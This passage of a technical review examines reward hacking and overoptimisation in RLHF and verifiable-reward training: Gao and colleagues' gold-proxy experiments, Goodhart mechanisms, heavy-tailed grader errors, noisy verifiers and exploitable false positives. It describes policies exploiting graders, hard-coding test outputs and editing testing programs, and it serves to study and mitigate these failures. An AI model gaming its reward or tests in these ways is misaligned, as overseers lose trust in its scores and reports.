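*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) argues that training moves the policy away from the outputs on which developers fitted the reward model, so a reward model that was accurate on those outputs may be inaccurate on the ones the policy ends up producing. When a program checks the answers instead, the paper argues, there is no hidden reward to estimate, and the main difficulty is that correct answers may be too rare for the policy to learn from. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) says that replacing such a program with a learned reward model "reintroduces reward hacking".

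Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, disagree that the source of the reward is what matters. They argue that every grader compresses a complicated goal into a simple score, and that a policy can exploit whatever the compression loses, such as the validity of the reasoning behind a correct final answer. This is true, but it leaves open whether learning adds errors of its own. Answering that question requires a case where the goal is known exactly and the grader differs from it only because it was learned from examples, as in the best-known experiment on reward models.

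### A reward model in place of people

By 2022, researchers had often seen policies get worse while their reward-model scores went up. Nobody had measured the effect carefully, because that would have taken a very large number of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a second reward model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, called it the gold reward model, and defined its score as the true reward. They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences.

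The starting policy was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model scored each answer. Gao and colleagues always labelled the higher-scoring answer in a pair as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for testing and trained the proxies on the rest. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

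One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the answer that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score is erratic on single questions like this one, but averaged over many questions, it rises smoothly and then falls.

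A policy optimised directly against the gold model would have had no proxy error to exploit. The proxies differ from the gold model only because Gao and colleagues trained networks of limited size on a limited number of comparisons. The experiment therefore isolates the disputed error, the one that learning adds, although they designed it to save money on labels.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe their results with two formulas. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like a distance. If R is the gain in gold score, the curve for best-of-n is

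R = d(a − b d)

and the curve for reinforcement learning is

R = d(a − b log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants a and b to the data, and their values differ between the two methods. In both formulas, a larger a means a faster gain and a larger b means an earlier fall.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/2b, where it is a²/4b. The gain then falls to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 standard deviations when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. It falls to zero at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion draws.

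For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, which reaches zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain peaks there at b × exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148 nats. The gain falls more slowly than in best-of-n, and the position of the peak is very sensitive to the ratio of a to b.

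Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. When they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, the new results followed the curve. They are less satisfied with the formula for reinforcement learning, whose slope is infinite at d = 0. They tried versions with a finite slope there, but these either extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

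Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or damage. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A developer therefore cannot assume that an amount of divergence that is safe for one method is safe for the other. The methods look more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

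### What moved the peak

If the damage comes from fitting error, a better fit should reduce it, and it did. With the policy and the number of comparisons held fixed, b fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter count. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the pattern was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

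Training on new comparisons improved the reward model more than training for longer on the same ones. A reward model that gives both responses an equal chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, one pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686. Four passes gave 0.684 and did not improve the gold score after optimisation. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons took the same number of training steps as those four passes, but gave a loss of 0.655 and a substantially better gold score.

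Changing the policy's size made less difference. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. Adding a KL penalty to the reward let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but not a higher gold score, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

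### Which mechanism bends the curve

Gao and colleagues interpret their constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms. They start with the regressional one, where the proxy is the goal plus independent noise. Suppose that the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, and that we measure gains from the average. Then

expected goal gain = proxy gain × goal variance / (goal variance + noise variance)

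This follows because, when two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. Since the noise is independent of the goal, the covariance of the goal with the proxy is the goal's variance, and the proxy's variance is the sum of the goal's variance and the noise's variance. Gao and colleagues also prove that the formula holds approximately when the noise is small and bounded, whatever its distribution.

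If the goal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5, the multiplier is 1/1.5, or two thirds. An output with a proxy gain of 3 then has an expected goal gain of 2. Raising the proxy gain to 6 doubles the shortfall from 1 to 2, but it also raises the expected goal gain to 4. Even with a noise variance of 9, a proxy gain of 3 gives an expected goal gain of 0.3. The multiplier is always positive and doesn't depend on how far we push, so more optimisation never lowers the expected goal value.

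The gold scores did fall, so this model cannot be the whole explanation. Either the noise has a different shape, such as a thick tail, or another mechanism is involved. Gao and colleagues mostly favour the second explanation and divide their curves as follows.

- They attribute the shortfall in a to regressional Goodhart. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, and without the b term the gold score would do the same with slope a. If the proxy's slope were 0.9 and a were 0.6, the gold score would gain two thirds as much as the proxy score, as in the example above.
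- They attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart. As optimisation continues, the policy's outputs leave the range on which the proxy was trained, and the relationship between proxy and gold scores weakens. On this reading, b falls in larger reward models because they are more robust outside that range.
- Causal Goodhart would occur if the proxy rewarded a feature, such as length, that accompanies quality without producing it. Gao and colleagues expect this to look the same as the regressional kind in their data.
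- They expect no adversarial Goodhart, because they think their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that the curves may stop holding once models are strong enough.

### Problems with the assignment

This division is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it, because Gao and colleagues never varied the noise while holding the range of the training data fixed, or the reverse. The constant b measures how far the gold curve departs from a straight line, and anything that bends the curve will increase b.

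It is also hard to interpret *a* as a reflection of noise in the reward model. This interpretation compares the slopes of the gold and proxy curves, but the proxy scores are not quite linear in *d*. Gao and colleagues report that a straight line fitted the best-of-n proxy scores badly and that they found no satisfactory formula for them. In reinforcement learning, *a* is the gold gain at one nat, not a starting slope, because log *d* is zero when *d* is 1. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats would have changed the balance between *a* and *b* for the same data, but the amount of noise in a reward model cannot depend on the unit. Gao and colleagues also found that a single value of *a* fitted reinforcement learning against proxies of every size. That is odd if *a* reflects noise, because a proxy with 3 billion parameters should be much less noisy than one with 3 million.

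It is also unclear what "outside the training range" means for best-of-n. The same policy generated the training pairs and the n candidates, so the winner out of 60,000 draws is an output the policy would produce anyway, though very rarely. Perhaps the proxy scores such outputs wrongly because its training data included few or none like them, which would be extremal Goodhart. Or perhaps the proxy makes a few very large errors on ordinary-looking outputs, and a search through 60,000 candidates finds them. Either would produce a fall, and the fitted curve cannot distinguish between them.

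The gold model is itself a learned grader, and in the riddle above it scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because their set-up leaves out any difference between the gold model's preferences and what people want. Strictly, their curves show growing disagreement between two networks. They also worry that reward models may make correlated mistakes. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate the same bad answer, the experiment does not detect the damage. The gold model may also underrate good answers of an unfamiliar kind, in which case part of the measured fall is not a real loss of quality.

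Wang and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that it "proves Goodhart's law" and call the decline a structural guarantee. The result is a curve with two fitted constants from one family of models and one set of prompts. The experiment also doesn't include a fixed metric, so it cannot show that a reward model does more damage overall than a program would. It does show that fitting a grader to examples creates exploitable error even when the labels are perfect, and that more parameters and more data reduce the damage. An answer-matching program doesn't have this kind of error because it isn't fitted to examples.

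### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Under it, the true reward a developer can gain with M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats is roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of K and log M.

They derive this from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no method can beat

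gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The K part holds because raising the average of a normal distribution by σ√(2K) requires a KL divergence of K nats. The M part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so the expected reward of those responses is the average. The best of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average.

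Collecting more data is therefore an inefficient way to improve safety. If p is 1, the gain is limited to 4.2 standard deviations with 3,000 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. These limits correspond to about 8.7 and 13.3 nats of optimisation, so a hundred times as many comparisons adds only 4.6 nats.

The theorem limits how much optimisation can gain, so it explains why more optimisation stops helping but not why the gold score then falls. To show that a policy can get close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. This is a Bayes estimate, the remedy that Demski and Garrabrant describe for regressional error. With this proxy, the expected true reward always equals the expected proxy score, so optimising harder never lowers the expected true reward. In this model, scarce data alone therefore produces a plateau.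 A fall requires a reward model that gives high scores to outputs about which its data provides little information, instead of scoring them as average. Real reward models evidently do this at least sometimes, and nothing in the standard training loss prevents it.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that each reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in that peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for the square root of M and 57.1 per cent for M. The pattern persisted when they added noise that changed a third of the labels, and when they reweighted the sampled responses by proxy score instead of picking the best one.

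So there is strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, and a statistical test could not separate the two formulas for the smallest proxy. With noiseless labels, the test favoured the square root for the two larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, and their gold model is again a learned grader. They recorded gold scores at every number of draws they tried but fitted their law only to the highest of these scores, so their fit doesn't test Gao's formula for the fall.

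### Training runs since 2022

Other researchers have found overoptimisation in actual training runs with openly available models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 70 and 160 million parameters and a different set of prompts. They retrained the proxy on fresh comparisons from the latest policy and repeated the process four times. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, as expected if it comes from gaps in the data, but a small amount remained after the fourth under every variant they tried.

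The finding that policy size hardly matters, which Gao and colleagues based on only two sizes, has held up less well. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports training policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters without a penalty for leaving the starting policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimised severely at KL divergences that the other two reached without collapsing. This doesn't show that larger policies are more dangerous, because there is no steady trend with size and this kind of training is very sensitive to the learning rate. But it does suggest that a KL divergence that is safe for one policy may not be safe for another, even with the same method.

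Umer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against an ordinary reward model. Its results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers, improved at first and then got worse. By the third pass through the data, its length-adjusted win rate was 41.9 per cent. Umer and colleagues blame the use of a single score, which combines qualities such as accuracy, safety and style and lets training favour whichever affects the score most. They switched to a reward model that compares answers along three learned dimensions, normalised each dimension separately, and added a controller that shifts weight away from any dimension that begins to dominate. With these changes, the win rate rose to 56.5 per cent.

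The single score was not the whole problem, because the policy still got worse as training continued when the grader scored three dimensions with the controller switched off. By the fifth pass, it was 8.7 points behind the controlled run. With a smaller grader of 2 billion parameters, the gap was 10.9 points. A unit test also gives a single score, but the policies that Zhang trained against leaky tests for hundreds of steps did not decline in this way. The comparison is loose, since the tasks, policies and judges all differ, and Umer and colleagues relied on a language model to decide which answers were better. Still, it is more consistent with the view that fitting a grader creates its own errors than with the view that any compressed score will do the same damage.

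## The case that the structure of the error matters more than the kind of grader

Umer and colleagues' policy got worse when trained against a reward model, while Zhang's policies did not get worse when trained against leaky unit tests. A third view attributes this difference mainly to which outputs each grader scores wrongly, by how much, and whether the policy can produce them, rather than to one grader being learned and the other written by hand. A frozen reward model is a fixed function, so it gives a text the same score throughout training. If all its scores were copied into a table, training a policy against the table would produce the same updates.

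Not every grader is a fixed function. Some developers retrain the reward model as they go, as Wolf and colleagues did. A judge that writes out its reasoning may give different verdicts on the same answer, although its chance of accepting that answer stays fixed. A policy that can edit the testing program can change its own grader, even though a person wrote the program. A hand-written grader can therefore be less stable than a reward model, because a policy that only writes text cannot edit the reward model's weights.

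Put this way, the argument is close to a tautology, since two graders that agree on the score of every output have the same effect on training. The substantive claim is that the structure of a grader's errors better predicts the results of training than the kind of grader does. To assess this claim, we need to know how different error structures affect training.

### Random errors

The simplest structure is an error that strikes at random. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The grader accepts a wrong answer with probability FP and rejects a correct one with probability FN, whatever else is in the answer. A wrong answer then earns FP on average, and a correct one earns 1 − FN. The difference between them is

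J = 1 − FP − FN

and the average score of any answer is FP + J × true reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant FP and leaves the true signal multiplied by J. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a grader that is always wrong. A grader that accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones has a J of 0.7.

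GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that correct answers therefore have an average advantage J/σ higher than wrong ones. In the simplest version of their model, the probability p that the policy answers a question wrongly changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the policy improves. If J is above zero, p shrinks towards zero however noisy the grader is, and the noise affects only how long this takes. With a J of 0.5, the same progress takes roughly twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". Nothing in the formula depends on how anyone built the grader.

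The formula also implies that p cannot change if it starts at exactly 0 or 1, so training cannot teach the policy a correct answer it never writes or reinforce a mistake it never makes.

Rad and colleagues tested the model on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the result of a full set of tests as the truth, flipped it at chosen rates and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting rewards for 1,410 steps. The Qwen model began at 12.8 per cent accuracy on held-out problems. The table gives its accuracy after training, averaged over five runs.

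| J | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 |

The policy improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was slightly negative, as the model predicts. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment does not show that noise leaves the final result unchanged. Rad and colleagues say they don't know where those runs would have ended.

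Their own theory also predicts a different result when training includes a KL penalty. Noise weakens the training signal, so the penalty offsets it sooner and accuracy is permanently lower. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a KL penalty in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those experiments also left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of updates, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

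The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the grader that made only false positives did worse. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite, that errors die out faster when there are no false negatives. The standard deviation, σ, seems a better explanation. When 12.8 per cent of answers are correct, the grader with only false negatives accepts about 4 per cent of all answers, so σ is 0.19 and J/σ is 1.6. The grader with only false positives accepts 74 per cent, so σ is 0.44 and J/σ is 0.7. But J/σ can't fully explain the results, because the grader with a J of 0.7 also starts with a J/σ of about 1.5 and produced a better policy than either.

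Zhang uses the same theory to explain why false positives did not grow in training on the leaky unit tests. Those tests still separate right programs from wrong ones on average, so J is positive. But the theory also predicts that wrong programs will disappear, and Zhang saw a decline in only one of the three model families.

### How much noise a policy can stand

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of random errors in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems graded by an answer-matching program, and reversed the program's verdicts on a random 40 per cent of questions. Accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent, compared with a peak of 75.85 per cent when no verdicts were reversed. Training failed only when they reversed the verdicts on half the questions.

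When the chance of a flip is 40 per cent in both directions, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4, or 0.2. But Lv and colleagues flipped the grades of all answers to a chosen question together. J is −1 on those questions, so the updates favour wrong answers, and 0.2 is only the average over all questions. The policy can therefore improve only if what it learns from the other 60 per cent of questions carries over.

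Lv and colleagues chose to flip the answers to whole questions because they thought that flipping individual answers would only slow training down. Gupta and Joshi report the opposite pattern on code. Flipping up to 15 per cent of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10 per cent of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. So the grouping of errors matters even when they are random, and J does not capture it.

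J also doesn't account for the policy being trained. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv's experiments when 30 per cent of questions were flipped. J is 0.4 at that level of noise, which should only have slowed learning. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's poor tolerance of noise to weaker reasoning ability, and they limit their claim to models that reason well before training starts.

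Qwen may have seemed robust because it had already seen many of the test problems. Other researchers found that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60 per cent of the text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the model should have learned nothing from them. Researchers disagree about why it appeared to, but results from Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 are weak evidence about how much noise policies in general can tolerate.

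Zhu and Kang dispute the optimistic reading in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). They used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Gupta and Joshi think the two findings are compatible because the errors differ. Random flips reward varying wrong answers, but a wrong reference drawn from the model's own mistakes always rewards an answer the model was already inclined to give. If so, this supports the third view, because an answer-matching program did the marking in both cases.

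Lv and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on the choice between rules and networks, though they designed it to find out why rewarding wrong answers did so little harm. They suspected that the reasoning in those answers was still worth rewarding, so they stopped checking answers and used a simple program that awarded 0.025 for each appearance of any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1, with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 70.21 per cent and later declined. The policy had learned to keep reconsidering its work from new angles, which avoided the repetition penalty, until it ran out of space before giving an answer. A hand-written rule had produced the same kind of rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with reward models.

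### Rare errors of enormous size

A grader that only accepts (1) or rejects (0) cannot be wrong by more than 1 on any output. A reward model can usually return any number, so the size of its rare errors matters too. Kwa and colleagues worked out the consequences for the KL penalty.

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A power law is heavy-tailed. Suppose that the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and that the starting policy has a probability of 10⁻¹² of writing one particular output on which the error is a million. Now raise the probability of that output to one in a thousand and leave the policy otherwise unchanged. The average proxy score rises by 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. The KL divergence is approximately

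new probability × log(new probability / old probability) = 0.001 × log(10⁹) ≈ 0.02 nats

With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above x is e⁻ˣ, an error of a million would have a probability of about e^−1,000,000. The same change to the policy would produce a KL divergence of about 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 nats.

With the heavy tail, exploiting rarer outputs takes even less KL divergence. An error of a billion has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to one in a million also adds 1,000 to the average proxy score, with a KL divergence of 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed error, some policy has a proxy score as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. Such a policy behaves like the starting policy almost all the time, so its true reward is hardly any better. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

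They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit, the error and the true reward are both light-tailed, and the two are independent. Similar results hold when the regulator keeps only outputs above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the remaining outputs eventually falls back to the average for all outputs if the error is heavy-tailed, but keeps rising if the error is sufficiently light-tailed.

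None of this depends on whether the grader is learned. Suppose a hand-written grader rewards fast code by dividing the old running time by the new one. If a bug in the timer can make the new time almost zero, the grader's errors have no upper limit, whereas a reward model whose last step squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 has limited errors. But limiting the size of errors rules out only the catastrophic case. The highest score possible from the judge that Huang and colleagues trained was a pass, and their policy still collapsed.

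The theorem also shows only that a bad policy exists close to the starting one, not that training will reach it. Each of Rad and colleagues' runs drew about 164,000 answers, so an output with a probability of 10⁻¹² would almost certainly not appear in a given run. A grader's error on an output that never appears has no effect on training. Training can still approach such an output gradually if reinforcing more common outputs makes it less rare. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think KL divergence would more likely grow large along with the proxy score than shrink to zero.

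To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, they examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with the smaller model and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with the larger. Both sets of scores looked roughly normally distributed. The larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

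Sampling can't find an isolated output with a probability of 10⁻¹², so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring text with a method developed for attacking language models. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. That is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, though a better search might find something worse. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, and they warn that future ones may have heavy-tailed errors.

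If reward models do have light-tailed errors, the falling gold scores in Gao's experiments are puzzling, because under the theorem for light-tailed errors the true reward should keep rising. One possibility is that Gao's proxies, which Kwa and colleagues did not measure, may have had heavier tails. The other is that the errors were not independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice, and without it, light tails guarantee much less.

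### When optimising further is useless and when it does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

In their simplest case of the weak form, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent and exponentially distributed. Once the threshold on the proxy exceeds 1, raising it further doesn't change the average goal among the selected options. This is because an exponential error is memoryless, meaning that if we know it exceeds some value, the expected excess is the same whatever the value. If the average error is 0.1, the average goal stays at 0.90. If the average error is 1, it stays at 0.58, hardly better than the 0.50 from choosing at random.

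The strong form can appear when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer rules of thumb for how selective we can be before the proxy stops being informative. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 over all options and the error is normal, we can keep only the best option in about 50 billion. If the error follows a power law, we should keep at least the top 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. So two graders with the same correlation on a test set can differ enormously in how much we can optimise against them before they stop being informative.

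When the error is independent of the goal, heavy tails can at worst bring us back to an average result. The result can be worse than average only if large errors fall disproportionately on bad outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error always has the same mean and variance but its tail is thicker for worse outputs. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

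Majka and El-Mhamdi pursued the question of dependence in 2025. In their first case, the goal and the error are jointly normal. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. For a high threshold m on the proxy, the average goal is then approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the multiplier is two thirds, as in the earlier regressional result. It falls to 0.62 when c = 0.3, meaning the error tends to be high when the goal is high, and rises to 0.78 when c = −0.3, meaning the error tends to be low when the goal is high. The multiplier is negative only if a + c is negative, in which case the proxy and the goal were negatively correlated before any optimisation. So an error that is jointly normal with the goal cannot produce the rise and fall in Gao's gold scores, whether or not it depends on the goal.

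In their second case, the error follows a power law, and its largest values fall mostly on outputs with a low goal. As the threshold rises, the average goal shrinks towards zero, its lowest possible value. It shrinks faster when the error has a lighter tail, because an error of a given size then comes with an even lower goal. With a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, the average goal is about 0.01 for one power law and 0.0001 for one with a lighter tail. This reverses the result under independence, where lighter tails are safer. The example is artificial, but it shows that we can't judge how dangerous a grader is from the thickness of the tail unless we also know which outputs have the errors.

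### Errors that a policy can exploit

For language models, it is most useful to describe the outputs a grader gets wrong by features that a policy could learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi build their survey on a distinction from Egashira and colleagues. An error is random if, among equally correct answers, it doesn't depend on the question or on anything in the answer. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can exploit a systematic false positive if it can produce the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

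They conclude that the outcome depends on the structure of the error. Random errors mostly slow training. Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit lower accuracy gradually or do bounded damage, as with Zhang's leaky tests. Exploitable false positives can cause a collapse, or a plateau in which the true reward stalls while the proxy score rises.

J cannot be used to detect an exploitable error in advance, because it describes a grader and a policy together at one moment in training. Suppose a grader marks everything correctly except that it accepts any answer ending in a certain word, and 1 per cent of the policy's wrong answers end in it. Then J is 0.99, nearly perfect. But an answer ending in that word earns as much as a correct one, and on questions the policy can't solve, only that word earns a reward. As the policy uses the word more, the false positive rate climbs towards 1 and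 J falls towards zero. Egashira and colleagues argue in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) that neither J nor the overall error rate predicts which of the outcomes in their title will occur, and they support this with experiments in which they planted triggers for a policy to find.

Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) supply part of such a theory in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks). They assume that the grader is fixed, that it accepts every correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate, which is simpler than GRPO. They use "hack" to mean a wrong answer that the grader accepts.

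Let p now be the share of answers that the grader accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the proxy score improves by 20 points but correct answers fall from 54 to 48 per cent. In general, correctness falls when

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the grader accepts more answers.

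Moya and colleagues attribute the growth of q to two effects. The first, hack bias, arises because hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the more common hacks already are, the more the update favours them. Hack bias is never negative. The second, leakage, arises when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. Suppose correct programs have more branches than rejected ones, and programs that hard-code the expected outputs have even more. An update that favours correct programs by encouraging branching then helps the hard-coded ones most. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the share of hacks shrinks even though the grader rewards every hack.

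The effect of false positives on training depends on how hacks relate to correct and rejected answers in the policy's own parameters. This would explain how two graders with the same number of false positives can have opposite effects. But Moya and colleagues' result gives only the direction of change at one moment, and that direction can reverse later in the same run.

They also prove that nobody can detect hacks from the training record alone, even if the record includes every answer, verdict and gradient. Suppose the same grader is used in two cases, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where a third are hacks. Training uses only the verdicts, so both cases produce the same record, and an alarm based on the record must go off equally often in both. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers.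 The solution is an audit, in which somebody checks whether some of the accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the updates, and report that this reversed a fall in correctness in a language model.

The proof is less discouraging than it sounds, because it assumes no outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. A person can supply that knowledge by reading a few answers and noticing that they contain only opening braces. The proof also assumes that the grader accepts every correct answer, which is a poor fit for answer-matching programs because most of their errors are rejections of correct answers. But it applies equally to a judge, a reward model with a pass mark and a set of unit tests.

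### Does learning decide the structure?

Someone who thinks learned graders fail in additional ways can accept all of this and reply that learning is what gives a grader the dangerous structure. Gupta and Joshi's figures give this reply some support. In one test on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. Their J values are 0.90 and 0.50, so both graders would train a policy in the right direction if their errors were random. But a judge's errors can share a trigger, as the opening brace showed. Using several judges gives limited help because they make similar mistakes. In one study, nine judges built on leading models were worth about two independent ones.

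Judges' errors also seem to do more damage than random ones. Lv's policy improved with a grader that was right on only 60 per cent of questions, because the grader's errors were random. In another study, cited by Gupta and Joshi, judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate left a policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed. It supports the claim that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, but it also suggests that learned graders tend to have the worse structure.

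The tendency has many exceptions. In one test, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones, much as a strict answer-matching program would. One hand-written checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. When language models wrote tests for repaired code, 61.9 per cent of the tests were defective and rejected the known correct repair, whereas tests written by people usually err by accepting too much. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on what kind of grader it is.

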